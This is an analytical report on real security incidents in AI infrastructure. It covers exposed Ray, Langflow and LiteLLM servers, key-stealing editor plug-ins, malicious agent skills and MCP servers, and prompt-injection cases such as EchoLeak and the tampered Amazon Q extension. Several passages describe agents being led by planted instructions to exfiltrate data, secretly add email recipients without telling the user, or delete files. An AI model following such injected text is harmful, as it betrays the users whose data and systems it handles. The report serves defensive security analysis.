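In the October attack, the intruder logged in to a platform for AI agents with the master key and took the owner's token. The platform's involvement makes the attack look more like a borderline case, but nobody had to trick an agent into revealing the token. When the engineers gave experimental agents such a powerful token, they created the same kind of danger as the broad permissions granted to Context.ai, whatever the agents did with it.

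An AI agent may have helped the attackers. SOCRadar writes that an autonomous agent called "hackerbot-claw" stole the original Trivy token in February, and that TeamPCP used the access that remained after Aqua's clean-up. A better-behaved model might have refused to steal the token. But the counterfactual test concerns the victims' own models, and a human attacker could also have exploited the misconfigured workflow.

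Only some of the breaches in the campaign count as failures in AI deployments. Mercor's counts because the company named LiteLLM as the source, and a gateway like LiteLLM is part of an AI deployment. The European Commission lost its data through Trivy, a general security tool that many companies use without running any AI.

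## What happens when orchestration and gateway servers are exposed or unpatched?

Criminals stole credentials by altering LiteLLM releases. Unaltered software can also expose data, sometimes without any attacker. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations.

The fault was in a free library that ChatGPT's servers used to communicate with a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that requests to the cache took turns on a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover answer was in the right format for the next request, and ChatGPT showed one person's data to another.

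At 1 am Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that strangers saw the data of far fewer people, because someone first had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page.

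No attacker was involved, so this was a software failure and not a security incident in the strict sense. A better model would not have prevented it. OpenAI added a check that cached data belongs to the person requesting it, which should also catch similar bugs in other libraries.

### Ray accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it

In later cases, attackers searched for openings. The simplest is missing authentication, where a server does not check who is sending it instructions.

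Ray is a free framework that spreads AI work across a group of machines, called a cluster. Anyone who can connect to its control page can submit a program for the cluster to run. Researchers reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, in late 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disagreed because running submitted code is Ray's purpose and its documentation tells users to keep clusters on a protected network. The public record therefore marks the flaw as "disputed". Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so companies that relied on those tools got no warning.

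In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers. Its report, *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, lists what the machines held, including passwords to live databases, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A thief could have used the Hugging Face tokens to replace a company's published models. On most of the clusters that Oligo identified, attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners or a reverse shell, a connection that lets an intruder run commands remotely.

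Oligo dates the first mining program it noticed to 21 February 2024, a few months after the disclosure. A network address connected with the attack had been active since September 2023, so the attackers may have found the flaw before the researchers reported it, but this is weak evidence because an address can be reassigned to someone else. Oligo's estimate of almost a billion dollars is the value of the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken over. The victims' losses could be much smaller, or larger if thieves used the database passwords.

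Oligo did not name the victims, but it saw the attackers' commands in the job histories of real clusters, which is good evidence that companies were breached.

Anyscale is right that strangers can't submit jobs to a cluster on a closed network. But Oligo found that Ray's own guide to one common installation method encouraged users to make the control page widely reachable, so a warning in the security documentation offers little protection to people who follow that guide.

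Attackers exploited the same weakness in a second campaign. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how they used Ray's normal scheduling functions to spread their program to every machine in a cluster. They used only about 60% of the processing power to avoid notice, and they also shut down rival criminals' mining programs.

On 17 August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw could let someone run commands on a server without logging in. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, says a release of 26 November 2025 fixed it, almost nine months before the listing. US federal agencies had three days to update Ray or stop using it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA doesn't publish details of exploitation, so the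 listing doesn't show when the attacks began. Saglam also advised users to turn on token authentication, which lets a cluster reject jobs from callers without a valid token.

### Langflow ran code that strangers sent

Langflow is a free orchestration framework in which users build AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen, and these boxes can contain program code. One function was supposed to let visitors run a workflow that its owner had made public, but it also ran code that visitors submitted, without requiring a login.

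Langflow's developers published an advisory about this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, on 17 March 2026. Within hours, the security company Sysdig set up vulnerable copies of Langflow as honeypots, and it recorded the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) points out that nobody had published a working attack by then, so the attackers probably built theirs from the advisory's description. Five hours after the first attempt, an attacker was copying environment variables, which on a typical Langflow server include database passwords and API keys for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

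Sysdig writes that the stolen keys gave access to connected databases, but every attack in its timeline took place on Sysdig's own decoys. The attacks are therefore good evidence of how fast attackers moved and what they wanted, but they do not establish that any company lost data this way.

The flaw was one of many. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, knew of only one Langflow flaw under attack before 2026 and had added 11 more by mid-August. According to Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, CISA had listed six of the 12. The delays varied widely:

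- CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 on 25 March, six days after VulnCheck recorded its exploitation.
- For CVE-2026-0770, the delay was more than five months.
- Both listed CVE-2026-9198 on 4 August. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned the public about it two days later.

A company that waited for CISA before updating Langflow would have fixed some of these flaws late and left others unfixed. VulnCheck benefits from this comparison because it sells this kind of information, but anyone can check CISA's dates.

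Reiter and colleagues also tracked two intruders on VulnCheck's decoys. One arrived eight days after VulnCheck set up the machine, installed remote-access tools, and later ran a program that collected credentials in about 20 seconds. The other got in through a flaw that CISA had listed almost a year earlier. That intruder mined cryptocurrency, switched off the system's audit log, used a second Langflow flaw to install more software, and then began scanning for other victims. Patching only one of the two flaws would have left this intruder another way in.

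Attacks can begin months after a flaw is disclosed. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* covers a flaw that became public in January 2026 and that VulnCheck first saw attackers use around the end of August. Sysdig, citing the Zero Day Clock project, says the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. That median can include only flaws that attackers eventually exploited, and it does little to predict which new flaw they will exploit next. Sysdig also says organisations take about 20 days to install a typical update, which would have been quick enough for the January flaw but far too slow for the one in March.

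### LiteLLM's key check gave access to its keys

Database injection happens when a program pastes an outsider's text into a database query, so that the outsider can change what the query does. The usual protection is to send the text separately from the query, so that the database treats it only as data.

The LiteLLM gateway had this flaw in the code that checks each caller's API key. An attacker without a valid key could therefore read the gateway's database through that check. The database held virtual keys, the real keys for model providers, and the gateway's environment variables. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that an attacker might also have been able to change the data.

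After a researcher reported the flaw through LiteLLM's reward programme, LiteLLM released a fix and then published an advisory on its project page on 20 April 2026. GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which many automated warning tools read, on 24 April. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that Sysdig saw the first attack about 36 hours after GitHub added it. That was a little over five days after LiteLLM published the advisory. The longer figure is fairer to LiteLLM, because users who followed the project closely could have updated from the first day.

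The attacker immediately targeted the three tables with the most valuable secrets and ignored ordinary user records. Clark infers that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's public code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used a stolen key or created a new one, and Clark describes the event as an attempt rather than a confirmed compromise.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 8 May and gave federal agencies until 11 May to act. NVD published its entry also on 8 May, 12 days after the first attack, so companies that relied on either source learned of the flaw late. CISA's catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit.

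LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the flaw's practical impact depends on how a company has set up its gateway and what the database contains. The most important setting is whether strangers can reach the gateway. Clark advises keeping gateways off the public internet and replacing every key in any vulnerable gateway that was exposed to it. By default, LiteLLM accepts a virtual key from any network address, without the kind of restriction that protected Okta from the Drift intruder.

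Attackers soon exploited another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in a function that tests connections to tool servers. CISA listed the flaw in June. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who used it to install mining software on Wiz's honeypots. Outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine it with a second flaw.

The intruders on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys knew the software well. They searched the running program's memory for the master key because it was not stored in any file. On decoys that still used the default master key, they asked the model behind the gateway which model it was. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up the owner's model budget or move on.

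None of these LiteLLM attacks needed a model to misbehave, but Wiz also recorded attacks on other products that did. On decoys running Flowise, another program for building AI agents, and several similar products, someone sent prompts that apparently made the agents run system commands. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred their likely form from what the machines did afterwards. A perfect model would have stopped these attacks by refusing the prompts, but so would requiring a login to the server or denying the agent access to system commands. Sysdig names n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, as a further target of the same kind, because such tools often hold many keys and escape normal security reviews.

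### What CodeWall's agent could reach at McKinsey

A similar database flaw turned up in Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built to answer staff questions using the firm's own documents and research. On 28 February 2026, a security startup called CodeWall directed an AI agent to attack Lilli.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that Lilli had more than 200 functions that other software could call, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 had an injection flaw. CodeWall says its agent could read and change the whole production database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the model use had cost $20.

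CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts that the agent could reach. CodeWall says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws and their extent.

CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March and found the next day that McKinsey had closed all the open functions. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it "within hours". McKinsey and an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed clients' data. According to ig.technology, McKinsey added that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk.

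The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can count messages without opening them and a database can list files stored elsewhere. But McKinsey's assurance covers clients' information, while CodeWall says its agent retrieved real employee identifiers. CodeWall also says the file records included direct download links, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the files were never at risk. An independent test of those links would have resolved this, but McKinsey has since closed the route CodeWall used.

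CodeWall sells automated security testing, so it has a reason to make the result sound dramatic. But Price said that McKinsey's staff read and amended CodeWall's article before it appeared, which gave McKinsey a chance to correct plain errors. The flaw is well established, but the evidence for the full extent of the access comes only from CodeWall.

Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten them to insert bad advice into consultants' work or remove restrictions on what Lilli would reveal, but it does not report changing any. Such an attack would pass the counterfactual test even though its effects would appear in the model's answers. The altered instructions would reach the model through McKinsey's own channel, and even a perfectly behaved model could not distinguish them from McKinsey's own. CodeWall also claims that such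 a change leaves no trace, but this is too strong, because a company can set its database to record every change.

Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that these were "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system." The event counts as a researcher's demonstration. Price believes McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws permitted the test, and McKinsey did not dispute this in its statement.

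### Counting exposed servers and counting break-ins

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported 230,000 exposed Ray servers, a count taken from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records which machines answer and what software they appear to run. They confirmed that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised but gave no number, and they noted that some were honeypots. It is therefore impossible to calculate what share of the servers attackers had entered.

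The growth in exposure is uncertain too. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that only a few thousand servers were exposed at the time of the first campaign and describe the increase as tenfold, but ten times a few thousand is far less than 230,000.

A server that answers a scan is exposed, but a break-in also requires a flaw that the server's settings leave open and an attacker who finds and successfully exploits it. Scans count servers rather than companies, and one company may own hundreds of them. A scan can also miss past break-ins, since an attacker may have entered a server before its owner installed the fix. VulnCheck's count of "hundreds" of Langflow servers is a somewhat better measure of risk because it includes only machines that VulnCheck considered vulnerable.

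Honeypots, which are decoy systems, record attackers' activity. GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* counted 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a range of AI software. On Langflow, TrendAI captured 1,180 attempts against one function from May 2025 to July 2026, and VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three flaws.

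These totals can't be ranked or added up because the companies ran different decoys for different periods, and some counted sessions while others counted attempts. A single script can also produce thousands of attempts in a day. The attacks VulnCheck counted as "successful" were on machines it had deliberately left vulnerable. The honeypots do show that attackers constantly look for these servers, which a scan can't establish.

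Zenity's decoys also showed that a server can be worth attacking even if it holds no secrets. Intruders used hijacked AI servers to run their own agents, including some that attacked other organisations. The owner pays for the computing, and the victims may trace the attack back to the owner.

Wiz advises companies to treat any AI server that is on the internet without authentication as compromised. This rule is sensible for an owner deciding whether to replace keys, because replacing them unnecessarily takes some work, while a stolen key may cost thousands of dollars in a day. Applied to the Shodan figure, the rule would overstate the number of break-ins, because it would count all 230,000 exposed servers as compromised, including the honeypots.

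## How do malicious or faulty plug-ins, skills and tool servers do harm?

Users install malicious add-ons themselves and often enter a key or password to make them work. The publisher can therefore wait for victims, whereas the attackers who broke into Langflow and LiteLLM servers had to search the internet for targets. A legitimate add-on can do similar damage if its developer makes a mistake.

### What an add-on can reach

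An editor plug-in runs inside the program a developer uses to write code. Makari (2026) notes in *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* that such plug-ins run without a sandbox, which would limit what they can access. A plug-in can therefore read nearly everything the developer can, including source code, cloud credentials and keys for AI services.

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an AI agent, and it often includes small programs. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses one. The agent reads the skill's name and description at the start of a session. When a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions into the model's context, then runs any programs they call for, usually with all of the user's permissions. A skill can therefore do harm through its programs, which can steal files directly,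 or through its instructions, which can lead the agent to steal them.

A tool server's access depends on where it runs. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that a local server runs under the user's identity and can read the user's files and environment variables. A remote server cannot open those files, but it receives whatever the agent sends and may hold credentials for the user's accounts. Both kinds also place tool descriptions and results in the model's context. The model reads a tool's description when deciding whether to use it, and researchers call it "tool poisoning" when someone hides instructions for the model there.

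### Working plug-ins that stole keys

On 16 June 2026 JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, received reports about 15 plug-ins in its marketplace. The plug-ins offered AI chat, code review, bug-finding and similar help, and worked as advertised. To use one, a programmer pasted in an API key for a provider such as OpenAI or DeepSeek and clicked "Apply". The plug-in saved the key and immediately sent a copy to the attackers' server.

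Programmers had little reason to be suspicious, since a plug-in that calls a model needs a key. JetBrains (2026) said that its automated checker tested whether plug-ins were compatible with its editors and was not designed to find malware. Each function the plug-ins used looked normal by itself. The company also warned that its verified-vendor badge confirms a publisher's identity but does not guarantee that the code is safe.

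The first plug-in appeared on 31 October 2025, so the campaign ran for more than seven months. Makari's company, Aikido, which sells malware detection, counted close to 70,000 installations. Makari cautions that publishers can easily inflate such counts, and the listings also carried fake five-star reviews. The total is also doubtful because more than three quarters of it comes from two plug-ins released on 9 and 10 June, only a week before JetBrains received the reports. Nobody has published how many programmers entered a key.

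The attackers also sold access to AI models through the plug-ins. A user who paid a small fee received a working key from the attackers' server. Makari suspects that these keys were taken from other users, which would make the campaign a small LLMjacking business. This is plausible because an honest company would be unlikely to give customers an unrestricted key to its own account, but it can't be confirmed until someone traces one of the keys to its owner.

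JetBrains removed the plug-ins, banned the seven publisher accounts behind them and remotely disabled the installed copies, which took effect the next time each editor started. The stolen keys kept working until their owners revoked them. The case easily passes the counterfactual test, because the plug-in copied the key before sending the model any requests.

### How many skills are malicious?

Skills came to Anthropic's Claude Code in October 2025. Within three months, two public collections listed more than 98,000 of them, and neither collection vetted what it listed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, downloaded 98,380 skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in stages:

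1. Software searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and a language model looked for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment that contained fake keys, and recorded which files it opened and where it sent data. 762 skills did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

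That is 0.16% of the skills examined. An earlier study had flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, but it could not distinguish malicious skills from carelessly written ones. A program that reads an environment variable may be stealing a key or starting up normally, and a scanner that only analyzes the code often can't distinguish the two.

The security company Snyk found a similar gap. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues report that 13.4% of 3,984 skills had at least one critical problem, but they confirmed only 76 as malicious. This is partly because they did not have time to review every skill their software had flagged. They also separate malicious skills from vulnerable ones, whose developers meant no harm but, for example, made the agent handle passwords unsafely. The larger percentages include both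 kinds, so they are not a count of attacks.

The true number is at least 157, because Liu and colleagues tested each skill for only 60 seconds. They rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more among all the candidates. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that waits for some condition and had not run during the test. The researchers do not say how many of these would have done harm. If a tenth of the skills with dormant triggers among all the candidates were malicious, the total would more than triple.

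Most of the confirmed malicious skills fetched and ran code from the attacker's server, often to collect passwords and keys. A smaller group tried to make the agent act against its user. One email skill contained instructions to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages and not to mention this in conversation. Another skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, with three added lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" program that uploaded the user's files to the attacker. The file was 487 lines long, so someone skimming it would probably have missed the addition.

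One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills. Each of those 85 imitated a different brand and contained the same 26 lines of reassurance, including the slogan "Your credentials, your choice", while it installed code from the attacker's server.

### Ordinary malware in a new wrapper

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills. Of these, 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. These skills are advertised as useful, for instance for working with Google Workspace, but their instructions require the user or the agent to first install a helper program, which is malware.

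The researchers conclude that most of these skills, 247 of which targeted cryptocurrency, are conventional malware that reaches its victims in a new way. Criminals have long stolen passwords and copied files, but now an agent may treat a dangerous step as part of its task. For example, reading a password can look like part of setting up a login.

Antivirus results support this conclusion. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the 703 skills but only 21.6% of a larger test set, most of which the researchers had generated to include attacks that criminals rarely use. Existing tools therefore detect much of what criminals publish now, but they would miss many attacks that work through instructions alone.

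Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, or 81%. The sampling method exaggerates this share because the researchers started from public reports of malicious skills and then gathered other skills from the same accounts. A prolific publisher contributed many skills if it had been reported, but might contribute none if it hadn't. But Liu and colleagues did not start from known attackers, and one publisher still accounted for 54.1% of their confirmed cases, so it is reasonable to believe that a few campaigns dominate. The exact percentages reflect the habits of a handful of criminals and could change as soon as one of them tries something else.

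Two studies of skills from ClawHub report very different rates of prompt injection, and much of the difference is probably due to how they label skills. Guo and colleagues call prompt injection nearly absent from their sample, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk report it in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills. The Snyk researchers count any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which can include a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues use a fake prerequisite as an example of prompt injection early in their paper, but they classify most such skills as malware delivery.

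The result of the counterfactual test depends on who installed the fake helper. If a person read the instructions and installed it, the model played no part. If the agent installed it, a perfect model might have refused, so the case would be mixed. None of the three studies followed real victims, so the finding that most malicious skills are ordinary malware does not show how often a model was at fault.

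Twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself, a kind of attack that has no close parallel in older malware. One changed Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill would probably not have removed that setting.

The public collections took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. But when Snyk published its results in February 2026, users could still install eight of the 76 skills its researchers had confirmed as malicious. The number of people who ran any of these skills is unknown. Snyk's researchers saw high download counts on some of them, but attackers can inflate those counts.

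### A server that copied its users' email

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. Its genuine tool server, available on GitHub, lets AI assistants send messages and track campaigns, according to The Hacker News (2025). In September 2025 a developer published an imitation called "postmark-mcp" on npm. Postmark had never published its own server there, so anyone looking for it on npm could find only imitations.

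The first 15 versions did nothing suspicious. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that made the developer a hidden recipient of every email. Emails sent by software often contain invoices or password reset links, and a thief who receives a reset link in time may be able to take over the account.

Koi, the security company that discovered the change, called this the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. It reported 1,500 downloads a week and said the package was part of hundreds of developers' workflows. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of more than 1,643 downloads. None of these accounts names a victim, and as with LiteLLM, there may be far fewer victims than downloads.

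The developer later deleted the package from npm. That prevented new downloads, but copies already on users' computers would have kept forwarding email until someone removed them.

Even a perfect model could not have prevented this theft, because the server added the extra recipient after the assistant wrote the email, and the model could not see the change. The email skill that Liu and colleagues found produced the same result, but it relied on the agent following an instruction to add the recipient. A perfect model would have refused, so that failure was partly in the model.

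### Asana's server showed customers each other's data

In May 2025 Asana, which makes work-planning software, introduced a tool server that let AI assistants read and update a customer's projects. In early June the company discovered a bug that could show one customer's information to users at another, and it took the server offline for almost two weeks. Asana said the bug affected about 1,000 customers and reported no sign of an attack.

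The Asana bug, like the one that showed ChatGPT users each other's chat titles in 2023, was a software failure and not a security incident in the strict sense. An assistant could make a proper request and receive data from someone else's account. Even if the model flagged unfamiliar project names, the data would already have left its owner's account. Customers could not have found the bug by inspecting a package before installing it, because the server ran on Asana's machines.

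### Faults in honest tool servers

Asana's bug became known because customers' data was at stake, but researchers find many other faults before anyone reports harm. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) identifies 24 flaws in MCP software from public CVE records up to February 2026. In 18 of them, the software passed outside input to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command, without checking it properly. Programmers made the same mistake in web applications long before MCP existed.

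Using a tool server from a well-known publisher gives some protection against malice but much less against mistakes. Three of the critical flaws were in a server that Anthropic published for working with Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. One let an attacker who could influence the agent's request run commands on the developer's computer. Another let a request reach files outside the project the user had approved. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025.

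In July 2026, the independent researcher Padilla found 640 tool servers on the public internet and ran automated tests on 414 of them. After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' developers. One server had a document search box that was open to database injection, the same weakness that exposed LiteLLM's keys. Another had a tool for fetching web pages that an attacker could apparently direct to the cloud provider's internal address for credentials. Padilla inferred this from a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a normal request, but deliberately retrieved no credentials, so the test did not prove that they could be stolen.

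One server can have several vulnerabilities, so the 68 found may affect fewer than 68 of the 414 servers. The sample also does not represent all tool servers, because another scan had counted more than 21,000 on the internet and the study left out local servers, which may be the majority. Only 19 of the 68 reports were public when Padilla wrote, so outsiders could not yet check most of them. A researcher found all 68 vulnerabilities through testing, and the study does not report that criminals had used any of them.

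Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth. A server without OAuth may still ask for an API key or another token, so Padilla goes too far in calling these servers "unauthenticated" at one point. In the one scan for which Padilla published the number, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential, which is a better estimate of how many were open to strangers. Some of these may have offered only public information, which needs no login. Others appear to have been dangerous, because across all 640 servers Padilla counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested that they let anyone run commands on the server.

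Of the 464 servers in that scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. Such short lifespans give attackers less time, but they also make faults harder to repair, because a developer may put the same code back online at a new address before anyone can warn them.

### Why approval at installation does not cover later changes

A user who installs an add-on approves a name, a description and perhaps a list of permissions, but the add-on's code and tool descriptions can change afterwards. The developer of a local tool server can publish a new version, and a computer that fetches the newest release will run it without further approval. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without changing anything on the user's computer. The agent also fetches the tool descriptions again when it connects to the server, so the text that enters the model's context may differ from what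 the user read.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often such changes happen. The study covered all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 in the public MCP registry, a directory where users and their software can find tool servers. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 40.6% of these servers had made at least one silent change, in which the server kept its identifiers but altered what it advertised or where it sent data.

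Most of the silent changes were probably harmless, because the most common kind was a rewritten description, and honest developers routinely rewrite descriptions. The percentage also leaves out servers with only one version, and is about 17% when calculated across the whole registry.

A smaller and more worrying group of 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, kept their names but moved to a different host, so users' data began going to another machine. Kraishan believes that most of these were routine moves between hosting companies. But a criminal who had taken over a server's listing would leave the same record, and neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish the two. MCP also has no way to notify existing users that the host has changed.

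Of the servers that changed, half first changed on the day they appeared. A company that spends a week reviewing a server may therefore approve a version that the developer has already replaced.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless developers produce both, which is more likely than one causing the other. The weaknesses were reported by a scanner, and only 56% of the findings Kraishan sampled and checked by hand were correct. The link is therefore a useful warning sign but proves little about any particular server.

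The same scanner found no obvious tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers whose code Kraishan could examine, though it could have missed cleverly disguised instructions. Padilla's automated tests flagged possible tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers, but the tests covered several kinds of suspicious behaviour, and Padilla does not report how many of the alerts were correct. Tool poisoning is the most widely discussed attack on tool servers, yet it still appears to be rare in the registry, while ordinary configuration mistakes are common.

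The registry does not record tool definitions, which describe to the model what each tool does and what information it needs. Kraishan recommends that it do so, and that software ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to a new host. These measures would help with some changes, but they would not have exposed postmark-mcp, whose email tool could keep the same description while the code behind it began to copy messages. Staying on version 1.0.15 of the package would have prevented that theft. Users can't do this with a remote server, because they never hold a copy of its code. People also tend to stop reading a consent request that appears every few days.

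Skills can also change after they are reviewed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub relied on material from outside addresses that could alter what the agent did. One skill, from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had agents check the site regularly and replace their saved instructions whenever a newer version appeared. Whoever controls the site could therefore give new instructions to every agent that follows the skill. The researchers describe this as a danger but do not report that anyone has exploited it.

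Users of well-known products face the same problem when someone tampers with an update. In July 2025 an attacker altered the extension that runs Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, in the editor VS Code. Amazon's build system held a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public source code. Amazon's release process then published the altered extension as version 1.84.0. The added code was meant to instruct the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

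Users of this extension had chosen the genuine product from its publisher, as had those who received the altered Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace. No check when they first installed it would have warned them. According to Amazon, the added code contained a syntax error and never ran. The company revoked the token and released a clean version, but the altered one had been available for about a week, so a user who waited three days before installing each update would still have received it.

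## When is the model part of the failure after all?

The code that an attacker added to Amazon Q was meant to do damage by instructing the assistant, so the attack needed a model that would obey. The strongest objection to blaming only the systems around the model is that a model may follow instructions in the text it reads. An ordinary program that can read a mailbox doesn't act on instructions in the messages, so an attacker who wants to misuse its access has to steal its token or break into its server, as the intruders did at Drift. If a language model reads the same mailbox, anyone who knows the email address can send it instructions, and some of them may work. A connector that was reasonably safe in an ordinary program can therefore become dangerous when a model uses it.

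Checking the input also helps less with a language model than with other software. A booking form can reject anything that isn't a date, but a language model accepts free text. As Ravia (2025) points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, free text is very hard to validate.

The objection applies to prompt injection but not to the thefts at Mixpanel, Fireworks or Drift, where the intruders copied the data themselves and no model read anything they had written. For prompt injection, the practical question is what each party could have changed.

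### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a research team at the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through it with a single email. The team called the flaw EchoLeak. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information into its answer. The answer was formatted so that the employee's software sent the information to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything.

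*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how three of Microsoft's safeguards against this failed: a program meant to recognise injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses from which the page could load content. The email got past the first because it read like an ordinary request to a human colleague.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and customers did not need to install anything. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a live product, but the only recorded thefts are Aim Labs' own tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists Microsoft's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database's as 7.5.

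Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already seen versions of the attack in a dozen products. Each one had access to private data, read text that an attacker could write, and could send data out. Researchers later found the same combination in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that an attack on this setup, called ShadowLeak, worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and computers might have seen nothing.

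EchoLeak is a mixed case. It fails the counterfactual test because a perfect model would have ignored the email's instructions, but the data would also have stayed inside if Microsoft had blocked the route it left by. In the invented payroll theft, the assistant held a token that no repair ticket required. Copilot had about as much access as its job required, since an assistant can't answer questions about email it isn't allowed to read.

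The parties had very different chances to prevent it:

- OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model Copilot used at the time, could have trained the model to resist such instructions better, though without any guarantee.
- Microsoft could have closed the outgoing route. It could also have kept outside email away from internal documents, as Reddy and Gujral recommend, but then Copilot could not compare a supplier's offer with the company's budget.
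- Customers could do very little. Ravia knew of no setting that would have stopped the attack.

Ravia's team develops filters against this kind of attack, so it stands to gain if existing filters fail. The claim about customers is still credible because Microsoft fixed the flaw without asking them to change anything.

Closing the outgoing route would have prevented the theft, but the model would still have followed a stranger's instructions. An attacker who could no longer extract data might have used an email to put a false bank account number into the model's answer about a supplier.

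### An assistant with too much power at Cline

In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on that machine.

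The sorting job could not change Cline's code or publish software. But it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials. Someone whose report misled Claude into running a command could therefore tamper with files the release job would later use.

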